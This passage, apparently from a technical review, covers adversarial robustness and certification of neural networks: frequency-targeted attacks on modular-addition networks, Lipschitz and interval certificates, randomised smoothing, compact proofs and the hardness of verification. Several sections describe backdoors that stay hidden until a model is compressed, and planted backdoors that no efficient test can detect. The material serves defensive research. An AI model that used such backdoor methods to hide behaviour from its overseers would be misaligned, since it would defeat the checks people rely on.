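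Weakening a frequency is a less effective attack than rotating it. Each term is largest for the right answer, so any sum of the terms with positive weights is too. In exact arithmetic, an attacker can therefore shrink any of the terms without changing the answer, as long as at least one remains. Real networks carry out the procedure imperfectly, so they need a margin between the right answer and the others. In one network from *The Clock and the Pizza*, which uses the three frequencies in the table, keeping the embeddings for all three gave 91.4% accuracy, while keeping them for only one gave 32.8%.

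#### Attacks on the network's own frequencies

*Attacking the Representation Manifold*, a study presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, uses this knowledge to predict attacks. It splits each change to the embeddings, the vectors that represent the two numbers, into a part that rotates the angles and a part that changes the signal's strength. It predicts that efficient attacks should act on the frequencies the network uses, and the experiments confirmed this. Successful PGD attacks concentrated on those frequencies, and attacks restricted to them from the start did about as well as PGD with full access to the network.

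The study also found that the overlap between two networks' frequencies predicts how well an attack on one works on the other. The transfer experiments on regression lacked this kind of explanation because nobody knew what the larger transformers had in common. *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) makes a related argument for other networks. When a network packs more features into its internal values than it can keep separate, the features interfere with one another, and attacks exploit the interference.

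An embedding is a row of a stored weight matrix, so a fixed change to one embedding, such as that of the number 7, is also a direction in weight space. Making the change in the stored matrix would affect every sum that includes a 7. For a tester, the result means that a few directions matter far more than the rest. A change to one column of the embedding matrix has 59 dimensions, and three frequencies account for only six of them. A random change puts about 10% of its squared length in those six dimensions, while an informed attacker can put all of it there.

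In the study, adversarial training made the networks more robust and spread their computation over more frequencies, as predicted. The spread may help because the right answer's lead grows as frequencies are added, as the table above shows. The extra frequencies also take up capacity, and the study links the spread to a trade-off between capacity and robustness. *Grokking Can Be Steered* describes two networks that add correctly using a small set of frequencies, although one depends on more of them than the other. Its tests removed frequencies but did not attack the networks, so they don't show which network is harder to attack.

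Robustness also depends on how the individual units are arranged. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a network with 512 hidden units trained to add numbers from 0 to 22. Each unit handled one frequency, and the units covered all 11. A single unit's output is noisy, but units with the same frequency have evenly spread phases, so most of the noise cancels when the network adds their outputs, which the paper compares to a majority vote. Small random errors in the units' phases should partly cancel in the same way, but an attacker who rotates all the units of one frequency in the same direction would avoid the cancellation. The slope for one unit, or for a random change to all of them, could therefore badly understate the risk.

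### Derivatives that identify an algorithm

Researchers have also used derivatives to identify which algorithm a network runs for modular addition. The Clock and Pizza algorithms both start by representing the two numbers as angles, but only the Clock has to multiply the cosines and sines of those angles. The Pizza averages the two embedding vectors and uses the direction of the result.

*The Clock and the Pizza* tells the two algorithms apart with a measure called gradient symmetricity. For inputs a and b and a possible answer c, take the gradients of c's score with respect to the embeddings of a and b. Gradient symmetricity is the cosine of the angle between these two gradients, averaged over many choices of a, b and c.

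A Pizza network's score depends only on the sum of the two embeddings, so the gradients for a and b are the same and the cosine between them is 1. In an ideal Clock with one frequency, the gradient for a points at the angle that represents c − b, and the gradient for b points at the angle for c − a. The cosine between them is cos(2πk(a − b)/59), which averages to zero over all pairs. The measured values were 99.37% for a network without learned attention, which the paper classed as a Pizza, and 33.36% for one with learned attention, which it classed as a Clock.

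This is a good use of derivatives, but it gives almost no information about robustness. The cosine between two gradients doesn't depend on their lengths, so multiplying every score by 10 would make every slope ten times steeper and leave the measure unchanged. A network can also have perfectly symmetric gradients and still be weak on some inputs. In the Pizza algorithm, each frequency's contribution is multiplied by |cos(πk(a − b)/59)|, because two vectors on nearly opposite sides of the circle almost cancel when averaged. For k = 1 and numbers 29 apart, the factor is 0.027, which leaves a single-frequency network almost no margin on those pairs. Networks make up for this with other frequencies, for which the same two numbers are not opposite. The gradients are equally symmetric with or without these other frequencies.

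Researchers now disagree even about which algorithm these networks use. In *On the geometry and topology of representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) examined networks released with the earlier paper. They grouped the units by frequency and studied the values entering each group. In both the supposed Clock and Pizza networks, two dimensions explained more than 99% of the variation, and the values formed the disc that results from adding two points on a circle. They conclude that both networks use the same algorithm and that the Clock does not arise naturally in practice.

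The measured 33% already fitted an ideal Clock poorly. *The Clock and the Pizza* uses the measure mainly to rule out the Clock, since a Clock can't have symmetric gradients. That inference still holds. But asymmetric gradients do not prove that a network is a Clock, because other details of the network can also make them asymmetric. If Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues are right, two networks that work in essentially the same way had very different derivatives.

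### Hand-coded and trained transformers

A network's algorithm is also known when a programmer writes its weights by hand, as Lintilhac and Shaikh (2026) did for a small transformer in *A Sharper Picture of Generalization in Transformers*. They compared it with transformers that learned the same functions. Each function takes a string of bits and adds up several parity terms, each of which checks whether the number of ones among certain bits is even. In the hand-coded transformer, an attention layer averages the relevant bits for each term, a small network turns each average into "even" or "odd", and a second attention layer adds up the terms. This design makes it exact on every possible string, including all of the more than one million strings of 20 bits.

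Lintilhac and Shaikh measured sharpness as the sum of the loss's curvatures over all the weights. They tested functions with one to 20 terms and one to five bits per term. The hand-coded transformers were about 100 times sharper than the trained ones, and their weights were also about 100 times larger overall.

Sharpness is directly related to directional derivatives here. The loss is the squared error, so when a network fits the data exactly, the sum of the curvatures is twice the average squared length of the output's gradient with respect to the weights. If both networks fit exactly, the one that is 100 times sharper has output slopes that are typically ten times steeper.

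Parity partly explains the steepness. The average of five bits can be 0, 0.2, 0.4 and so on up to 1, and the answer switches between even and odd at each step. The small network's output therefore has to go from 0 to 1 while its input changes by only 0.2. Lintilhac and Shaikh's upper limit on the sharpness of the hand-coded version grows with the cube of the number of bits per term.

The hand-coded network is right on every string. The trained networks were trained on 8,192 examples and did worse on new strings, with the gap widening as the terms became longer. Ranking the networks by their weight slopes would still make the trained ones look safer. For an attacker who can only change bits, that ranking would be reversed. It might be correct for an attacker who changes stored weights by a fixed distance, but Lintilhac and Shaikh did not attack either kind of network.

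The factor of 100 reflects differences in algorithm as well as implementation, because the trained networks often solved the task in a different way and rarely matched the hand-coded design closely. Lintilhac and Shaikh also show that the hand-coded weights are sharper than necessary, since other weights can do the same job with lower sharpness and a smaller overall size. Part of the difference therefore comes from their choice of weights for the hand-coded design.

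If an algorithm gives an attacker control, as one gradient step on unlimited labels does, every network that implements it has the same weakness. But a sound algorithm does not guarantee a robust network. Two networks can add numbers by the same Fourier procedure and get all 3,481 sums right, while one fails after a rotation of 3 degrees and the other withstands 40. To predict which network is fragile, a tester needs to know the frequencies each one uses and their strengths, as well as the procedure.

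## What would show that a learned algorithm is structurally immune?

To claim that a learned algorithm is structurally immune, a tester has to state which inputs, changes and outputs the claim covers. Written in full, the claim is:

for every input x in X and every change d in D, the output f(x; w + d) has property P.

For the modular-addition network, X could be all 3,481 pairs of numbers, D all weight changes of length up to 0.1, and P the statement that the correct sum gets the highest score. If the attacker changes the input instead of the weights, d is added to x rather than w.

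A proof of structural immunity has to cover every input in X, every direction in D and steps of the full permitted size, whereas a directional derivative covers only one input, one direction and a step that shrinks to zero.

*A Measure-Geometric Theory of Robustness in Machine Learning* (Huang, 2026) expresses a similar idea in terms of distance. For each input x, let φ(x) be the size of the smallest permitted change that makes the network fail. Immunity to changes of size up to δ means that φ(x) is greater than δ for every x in X. Huang treats whether a particular attack can find the failure as a separate question, so a failed search is only weak evidence about φ. Huang also measures the share of inputs for which φ(x) is at most δ. If inputs vary continuously, a share of zero does not guarantee immunity, because a single failing input has a share of zero and an attacker can still choose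 it.

### From a slope to a bound

Suppose the weights move a distance s from w in the direction v. The change in the output is the slope added up along the whole path:

f(x; w + sv) − f(x; w) = ∫₀ˢ (slope at w + tv) dt.

If the size of the slope never exceeds K on the path, the output changes by at most Ks. To cover every direction, the tester needs a limit on the length of the gradient at every point the attacker can reach.

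In the two-weight network at x = 1, the gradient is (w2, w1) when w1 is positive and zero when w1 is negative, so it is never longer than the weight vector. The weight vector starts with length √5 and has length at most √5 + t after a move of length t. Integrating this bound over a distance ρ shows that the output changes by at most √5·ρ + ρ²/2, which reaches 1 at ρ = 0.41. The output therefore stays at or above 1 for every weight change shorter than this. Weng and colleagues' curvature formula gave the same radius.

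The same result covers every positive input. Multiplying x by a positive number multiplies the output by that number, so f(x; w) = x · f(1; w) when x is positive. If the output at 1 is at least 1, then the output at x is at least x, which is half its original value of 2x. The network therefore provably keeps at least half its original output for every positive input and every weight change of length up to 0.41. This is a small example of structural immunity, because the way the network computes lets one calculation cover infinitely many inputs.

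If the slope is zero in every permitted direction throughout a connected set of changes, the output is exactly constant there. Finding zero slope only at the tested points does not establish this. Suppose the output is x + ReLU(u − 5) and the attacker controls u. The slope with respect to u is zero for every u below 5, so testing values from 0 to 4 shows no influence, but setting u to 7 raises the output by 2. The output also has to be continuous, since Goodfellow's staircase function has zero slope almost everywhere but still increases at its jumps.

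### Why the attacker needs a budget

No useful network withstands unlimited edits to all its weights. An attacker could replace them with those of a different network with the same architecture, or more simply, set the last layer's weights to zero and use its biases to give the same answer to every input. Only properties that hold for every possible setting of the weights survive, such as the fact that softmax probabilities sum to one. Any other property can be immune only if the threat model limits the size of the edits or puts part of the system out of the attacker's reach.

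Whether a certificate covers an attack depends on how the budget is measured. A certificate for weight changes of length up to 0.01 does not cover an attacker who flips a single bit, because one bit can change a weight by much more than 0.01. The certificate may also need to limit the set of inputs. If a network computes w · x, changing w by 0.001 moves the output by 1,000 when x is a million. The two-weight example avoided this problem only because the room for error grew with the input.

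### From a margin to a safe radius

Luo and colleagues note that for a differentiable function with one output on a convex region (one that contains the straight line between any two of its points), the smallest valid Lipschitz constant L is the length of the longest gradient in the region. The length of the gradient at one point is therefore only a lower limit on L.

Let m be the margin, or logit difference. If a change d moves the list of logits by at most L|d|, the worst case for the margin is that the right logit falls by L|d|/√2 and its rival rises by the same amount. The margin then shrinks by √2 · L|d|, so the prediction is safe for every change shorter than

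m / (√2 · L).

With a margin of 6 and L = 3, the safe radius is 6/(3√2) ≈ 1.41. *Theory of Minimal Weight Perturbations in Deep Networks* proves this for weight changes and extends it to other distance measures. The factor √2 becomes 1 if the distance is the sum of the absolute changes, and 2 if it is the largest single change.

The usual way to get L for a whole network is to multiply the constants of its layers, but the product can be far too large. Suppose one layer multiplies its two inputs by 10 and 0.1, and the next multiplies them by 0.1 and 10. Each layer has a constant of 10, so the product is 100. But the two layers together leave every length unchanged, so the true constant is 1.

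Designers can avoid this looseness by using orthogonal matrices, which preserve length. Luo and colleagues describe several ways to build them, including the Cayley transform. It takes a matrix B whose transpose is −B and returns

(I + B/2)(I − B/2)⁻¹,

where I is the identity matrix. In two dimensions the result is a rotation. Training can then adjust B freely, and the weight matrix stays orthogonal at every step. With orthogonal matrices and ReLU throughout, L is at most 1, and an image with a margin of 1 is safe against every input change of length up to 0.71. This certificate covers changes to the input only, because an attacker who edits the stored weights does not have to keep the matrices orthogonal.

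The constant covers all inputs, but the tester has to calculate the margin for each one. If inputs vary continuously and the network gives more than one answer, some inputs lie exactly on the boundary between two answers, where the margin is zero, so no classifier of this kind is immune on every possible image. The stated set X therefore has to leave out a band around each boundary, and the tester has to prove a lower limit on the margin over the rest. For a finite set such as the 3,481 sums, the tester can calculate every margin and use the smallest. Standard attention also needs a limit on the size of its inputs to have a finite constant (see the section on attention).

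### Certified regions in weight space

Another way to get a certificate is to track the range of possible values through the network. Suppose an attacker can change each weight of the two-weight network by up to ε. At x = 1, the lowest possible output is (1 − ε)(2 − ε), which is at least 1 if ε is at most 0.38. This bound is exact because the calculation uses each weight only once. When a weight is used more than once, the method can overestimate the range, and these errors build up in deep networks. For example, w − w is always 0, but the method would give a range from −2ε to 2ε.

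In 2020, Weng and colleagues certified the robustness of trained classifiers to weight changes, using linear bounds that are tighter than interval bounds. In 2021, Tsai and colleagues derived bounds on how much a network's margin can shrink when the weights in all its layers change at once.

*Theory of Minimal Weight Perturbations in Deep Networks*, from January 2026, approaches the problem from the other side by calculating the smallest change to one layer that produces a chosen output. Let z be the layer's input and c the required change in what the layer computes. The smallest weight change is

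c·z′ / |z|²,

the same rank-one matrix that converts an input attack into a weight attack. To find c, the paper works backwards from the chosen output through the later layers.

No layers follow the last one, so the smallest change to its weights that removes a margin of m can be computed directly. This change lowers the right logit by m/2 and raises its rival by m/2, and its length is m/(√2|z|). The logits change by at most |z| per unit change in these weights, so L is |z| and the Lipschitz certificate is also m/(√2|z|). The certificate is therefore exact for this layer.

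The smallest change is harder to calculate for earlier layers. ReLU discards negative values, so it can't always be inverted, and the formula may then give only an upper limit on that change. No closed formula covers changes to several layers at once, though the Lipschitz bound still applies. In the paper's tests, the exact formula and the bound gave results of the same order of magnitude, but those tests used estimates of L, which have the same weakness as CLEVER's estimates.

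The paper applies these results to model compression. An attacker can hide a backdoor that stays inactive until the user compresses the model. One form of compression applies singular value decomposition to a weight matrix and keeps only the k strongest parts. Write σ for a part's strength, v for its input pattern and u for its output pattern. If e has 1 for the right answer, −1 for its closest rival and 0 elsewhere, then compressing the last layer lowers the margin by exactly

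Σ σ_i (e · u_i)(v_i · z),

summed over the discarded parts. The answer flips if this sum exceeds the margin. The paper derives compression levels below which such an attack cannot succeed, and shows that low-rank compression can otherwise activate hidden backdoors reliably while the uncompressed model keeps its accuracy.

### Guarantees from added noise

Randomised smoothing, one of the certification methods in Luo and colleagues' review, needs no knowledge of how the network works. The user adds random noise with standard deviation σ to the input on each of many runs and takes the most common answer. Suppose one answer has probability p, which is more than a half. If an attacker moves the input by a distance s, the cloud of noisy inputs moves too, but most of it overlaps with the old cloud when s is small compared with σ. In the worst case, the probability of the original answer falls to

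Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − s/σ),

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below z. This stays above a half as long as s is less than σΦ⁻¹(p). For p = 0.9, the safe radius is 1.28σ. Noise can go on the weights instead, as in Chen and colleagues' guarantee for language models.

The tester has to estimate p by running the network, so the guarantee is probabilistic. If 1,000 noisy runs all give the same answer, the tester can say with 99.9% confidence that p is at least 0.993, which gives a radius of 2.46σ. If 100,000 runs agree, the radius grows only to 3.81σ. A tester who certifies 10,000 inputs separately at 99.9% confidence should allow for about ten false certificates. The guarantee also applies only to the version of the network that adds noise and takes a vote, not to the original network.

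### Removing the attacker's path

A network can be immune because the attacker's data never reaches the output that matters. Wurm (2026), in *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems*, studies a condition of this kind called non-interference. If a network N reads two kinds of data, a and u, non-interference means that

N(a, u) = N(a, u*) for every a, u and u*.

Wurm's concern is privacy, so u is secret data that the output must not reveal. The same condition protects an output from data that an attacker controls.

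In most language models, the attention mask prevents the prediction after the tenth token from depending on the eleventh. No edit to the weights can change this, so the property is structurally immune as long as the attacker can't change the code that applies the mask.

A design like this works only when the protected output does not need the untrusted data. When the output does need it, as when an assistant summarises an email, the designer can limit the data's influence instead of removing it. Suppose the one-step regression network gets 400 examples, and clips every label to the range from −10 to 10 and every product x_i′Gx_query to the range from −20 to 20. Each example then contributes between −0.5 and 0.5 to the prediction, so an attacker can move the prediction by at most 1 by replacing one example, and by at most 5 by replacing five. This limit holds for every prompt of that length.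 With only 40 examples, the limit rises to 10 per replaced example, which is more than the typical distance between two unrelated answers.

### Proofs that use the algorithm

Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, used their understanding of a learned algorithm to shorten proofs about it. They trained 151 small transformers, each from a different random start, to output the largest of K numbers, a task called Max-of-K. In the main experiments K was 4 and the numbers ran from 0 to 63, giving about 16.8 million possible sequences. Each transformer had one attention head and no other layers between its input and output. Their average accuracy was 99.92%.

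The learned algorithm gives more attention to larger numbers and copies whatever it attends to. Raising a number by one multiplies its attention by about 3.4. In the sequence 20, 19, 19, 19, the 20 therefore gets about 53% of the attention and the three 19s share the rest.

Each proof consists of a calculation, which derives a lower bound on a network's true accuracy from its weights, and an argument that this bound is valid for any weights in this architecture. A tester can therefore reuse the argument on an edited file and only has to repeat the calculation.

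The simplest calculation runs the network on every sequence. A shorter one relies on attention outputs being weighted averages. Because of this, if the network is right on certain simplified versions of a sequence, each with at most three different numbers, it is also right on the original sequence. Still shorter calculations use the algorithm directly. Numbers well below the largest get little attention, so these calculations can treat them as a group and use the worst case for their contribution. The table gives average results for the 151 networks.

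| Proof | Proven accuracy | Approximate number of operations |
|---|---|---|
| Run every sequence | 99.92% | 140 trillion |
| Check simplified sequences | 95.31% | 34 million |
| Group the small numbers | 70.2% | 2 million |
| Group them, and simplify the attention scores and skip connection | 61.0% | 2 million |
| Group them, without the averaging trick | 34.9% | 2 million |

The averaging trick in the last row deals with a common cause of loose bounds. Suppose a proof needs the lowest value of −y + (y + z), where y is 0 or 10 and z is 0 or 0.1. The true minimum is 0, but minimising the two parts separately gives −10, because it uses y = 10 in the first part and y = 0 in the second. The trick subtracts the second part's average over z, which is y + 0.05, from the second part and adds it to the first. The y's then cancel within each part, and the two minimums add up to 0.

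Gross and colleagues compared 102 proof strategies. Shorter proofs generally required more understanding of the network and gave looser bounds. The accuracy of that understanding also mattered, because among proofs of the same type, bounds were tighter for networks whose attention scores fitted the simple description more closely.

A high accuracy bound does not establish immunity. The 95.31% bound leaves about 790,000 sequences on which the network might fail, and an attacker needs only one failure. Even the true average accuracy of 99.92% means roughly 13,000 wrong answers. A tester could claim immunity for a smaller set X, containing only the sequences that the proof verified, if something outside the network rejected all others. The claim would cover attackers who choose the input numbers but not those who edit the weights.

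#### Small errors that multiply

The main obstacle to extending these proofs to longer networks is what Gross and colleagues call compounding structureless noise. A short proof replaces parts of the network with simpler ones and has to assume that the leftover errors combine in the worst possible way. When they simplified each of the matrices behind the attention scores separately, the bound on the combined error was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, which made the accuracy bound useless. The errors mostly did not reinforce one another, but there was no short explanation of why.

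*Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) shows how this affects deeper models. Earlier work had extended compact proofs to modular addition and to other group operations, with a new proof written by hand for each task. This paper tries to automate the step with a crosscoder, a tool that describes a model's internal values at many layers using one shared list of features. If ε is the error limit at one layer, K is the next layer's Lipschitz constant and r is the new error that the next layer's description adds, the limit becomes

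Kε + r.

With K = 2 and r = 0.01 at every layer, the limit exceeds 10,000 after 20 layers. The paper obtained useful bounds for single MLP layers of a 33-million-parameter language model but not for the whole model. Part of r comes from features that interact within a unit. Training the crosscoder to avoid such interactions raised the strongest feature's average share of a unit's input from 30% to 80%, but also increased the error in reconstructing the model's values by about 20%.

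Proofs can also help researchers choose between rival descriptions of the same algorithm. In *Evaluating Explanations*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) cite two published accounts of one kind of network that contradict each other, and say compact proofs are a promising way to evaluate such accounts. Jaburi also contributed to a proof in Gross and colleagues' paper. In the work on group operations, a more detailed account gave a tighter bound with a proof of the same length.

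A proof about a simpler stand-in for a network also holds for the network itself if the two are close enough. If every logit differs by at most δ on all of X, and the stand-in's margin is always above 2δ, then both give the same answers. Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, calculated certified limits on this kind of difference for single layers of language models. The stand-ins were sparse autoencoders and similar networks, which researchers use to identify a model's active features. Special training reduced the certified limit for one layer of GPT-2 by about 90%. Even so, they could prove for only two or three of the 20 strongest features that they stay among the strongest when an attacker replaces words with synonyms. This is partly because GPT-2 itself is fragile. Replacing one word with a synonym changed its next-word prediction 21% of the time.

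### How hard is exact verification?

An exact verifier either proves that a property holds for every permitted input or finds an input that breaks it. Each unit in a ReLU network is either on or off, and once the verifier fixes which units are on, the network is linear and easy to check. But 100 units have 2¹⁰⁰ possible on-off patterns, about 10³⁰, and no known method avoids such growth in the worst case. Wurm notes that the problem is co-NP-complete, so a method that was fast on every network would also quickly solve a large family of problems that most researchers believe have no fast solution. Checking non-interference is equally hard.

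Hard cases might depend on exact coincidences among the weights, in which case a little random noise would make them easy. Soltanalian (2026), in *Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy*, shows that it does not. The proof starts from a logic puzzle in which each of m clauses offers three ways to satisfy it, such as "A is true, B is true or C is false". Soltanalian turns the puzzle into a network with one hidden layer and four ReLU units per clause. If every assignment leaves at least u clauses unsatisfied, the network's highest output, over all inputs between 0 and 1, is exactly

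(m − u) / 3.

An exact verifier that finds the network's maximum output therefore also solves the puzzle. It is hard even to tell fully solvable puzzles from those in which at least a tenth of the clauses always fail. Some threshold between the two cases is at least m/60 from the maximum output in each. Adding noise with a standard deviation of about 0.0005 to every weight and bias almost never moves the output that far. So if exact verifiers were fast on average after such noise, whatever the starting network, randomised algorithms could also solve the puzzles quickly.

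#### A limit for every input

To show that noise cannot move the output too far, Soltanalian proves an inequality that covers all inputs at once:

largest change in the output over all inputs ≤ Σ c_q · |change in weight q|.

Each c_q is a fixed number that limits the influence of one weight or bias. In the two-weight network, if x lies between 0 and 1, a change in w1 alters the hidden unit by at most the same amount, and ReLU can't magnify it. The new value of w2 then multiplies this change, so if that value is at most 2.5, the limit for w1 is 2.5. The limit for w2 is 1, because the hidden unit's original value is at most 1. If each weight changes by up to 0.1, these limits give a bound of 0.35 on the output change for every input in the range, compared with a true maximum of 0.31.

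A proof of immunity to weight changes should take this form. It covers every input, every direction and steps of a stated size, and kinks do not affect it. In Soltanalian's networks, the influences add up to at most 23 per clause, so changing each weight and bias by less than about 0.0007 cannot alter the answer, however large the puzzle is. In deeper networks, the influences multiply from layer to layer, so the largest change that a tester can prove harmless is smaller.

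The hardness result applies to worst-case networks, and Soltanalian does not claim that trained networks are usually as hard to verify. The result also does not rule out verifiers that sometimes return "unknown", which include all the Lipschitz methods above.

Wurm shows that verification becomes harder still when the attacker can change the weights. In a network without ReLUs, two layers compute w2 · w1 · x, which is linear in x if the weights are fixed, so verification is fast. If the weights can vary, the output contains the product of two unknowns, and verification becomes as hard as deciding whether a general system of polynomial equations has a real solution. This holds even if each weight can move only within a tiny range. Wurm also describes a result that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, someone can plant a backdoor in a network so that no efficient test can detect it.

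### What verifiers can handle

Thirteen tools took part in the 2026 round of the yearly competition for neural network verifiers, and the benchmarks contained 3,618 problems, according to *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026). The winner, α,β-CROWN, propagates linear bounds through the network. If the bounds are too loose to decide a problem, it splits the problem into cases, for instance with a unit on or off, and tries again.

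The largest network in the benchmarks has 138 million parameters, but size alone is a poor measure of how hard a network is to verify. Some of the problems for this network allow only a single pixel to change, which leaves far fewer cases to check than changes to the whole image. The vision transformers have only 68,000 to 76,000 parameters, and their designers kept them to two or three layers because transformers are so hard to verify.

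One benchmark uses image classifiers trained to be easy to certify. The table shows results for three of them on 10,000 test images, with up to 1,000 seconds per image.

| Images and permitted change per pixel | Correct without attack | Proven correct under every permitted change | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 83.54% | 66.04% | 6.58% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 57.19% | 35.49% | 1.34% |
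| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | 41.21% | 27.81% | 2.36% |

The certificates are worst-case guarantees, but X consists only of the certified test images. The guarantees do not cover a new photograph until someone runs the verifier on it.

Small control systems come closer to immunity over a whole set of inputs. The cersyve benchmark tests whether a safety property holds in every state a controlled system can be in. Its networks have 1,000 to 4,000 parameters and two to six inputs. With so few inputs, a verifier can divide the whole input space into regions and check each one.

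Nearly all these problems keep the weights fixed, although the latest version of the tool NNV can also analyse weight changes. Many proofs also assume exact arithmetic, but computers round numbers, so an input very close to the threshold can pass on one machine and fail on another. In 2026 the organisers ran every claimed counterexample in one fixed software environment, but they acknowledge that this does not settle borderline cases.

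Complete language models cannot yet be verified. Ladner and Althoff propose verifying them one block at a time, by proving that every possible output of one block is in the set of inputs already certified for the next. For the GPT-2 layer they examined most closely, the certified set would have to be about five times larger for this proof to work.
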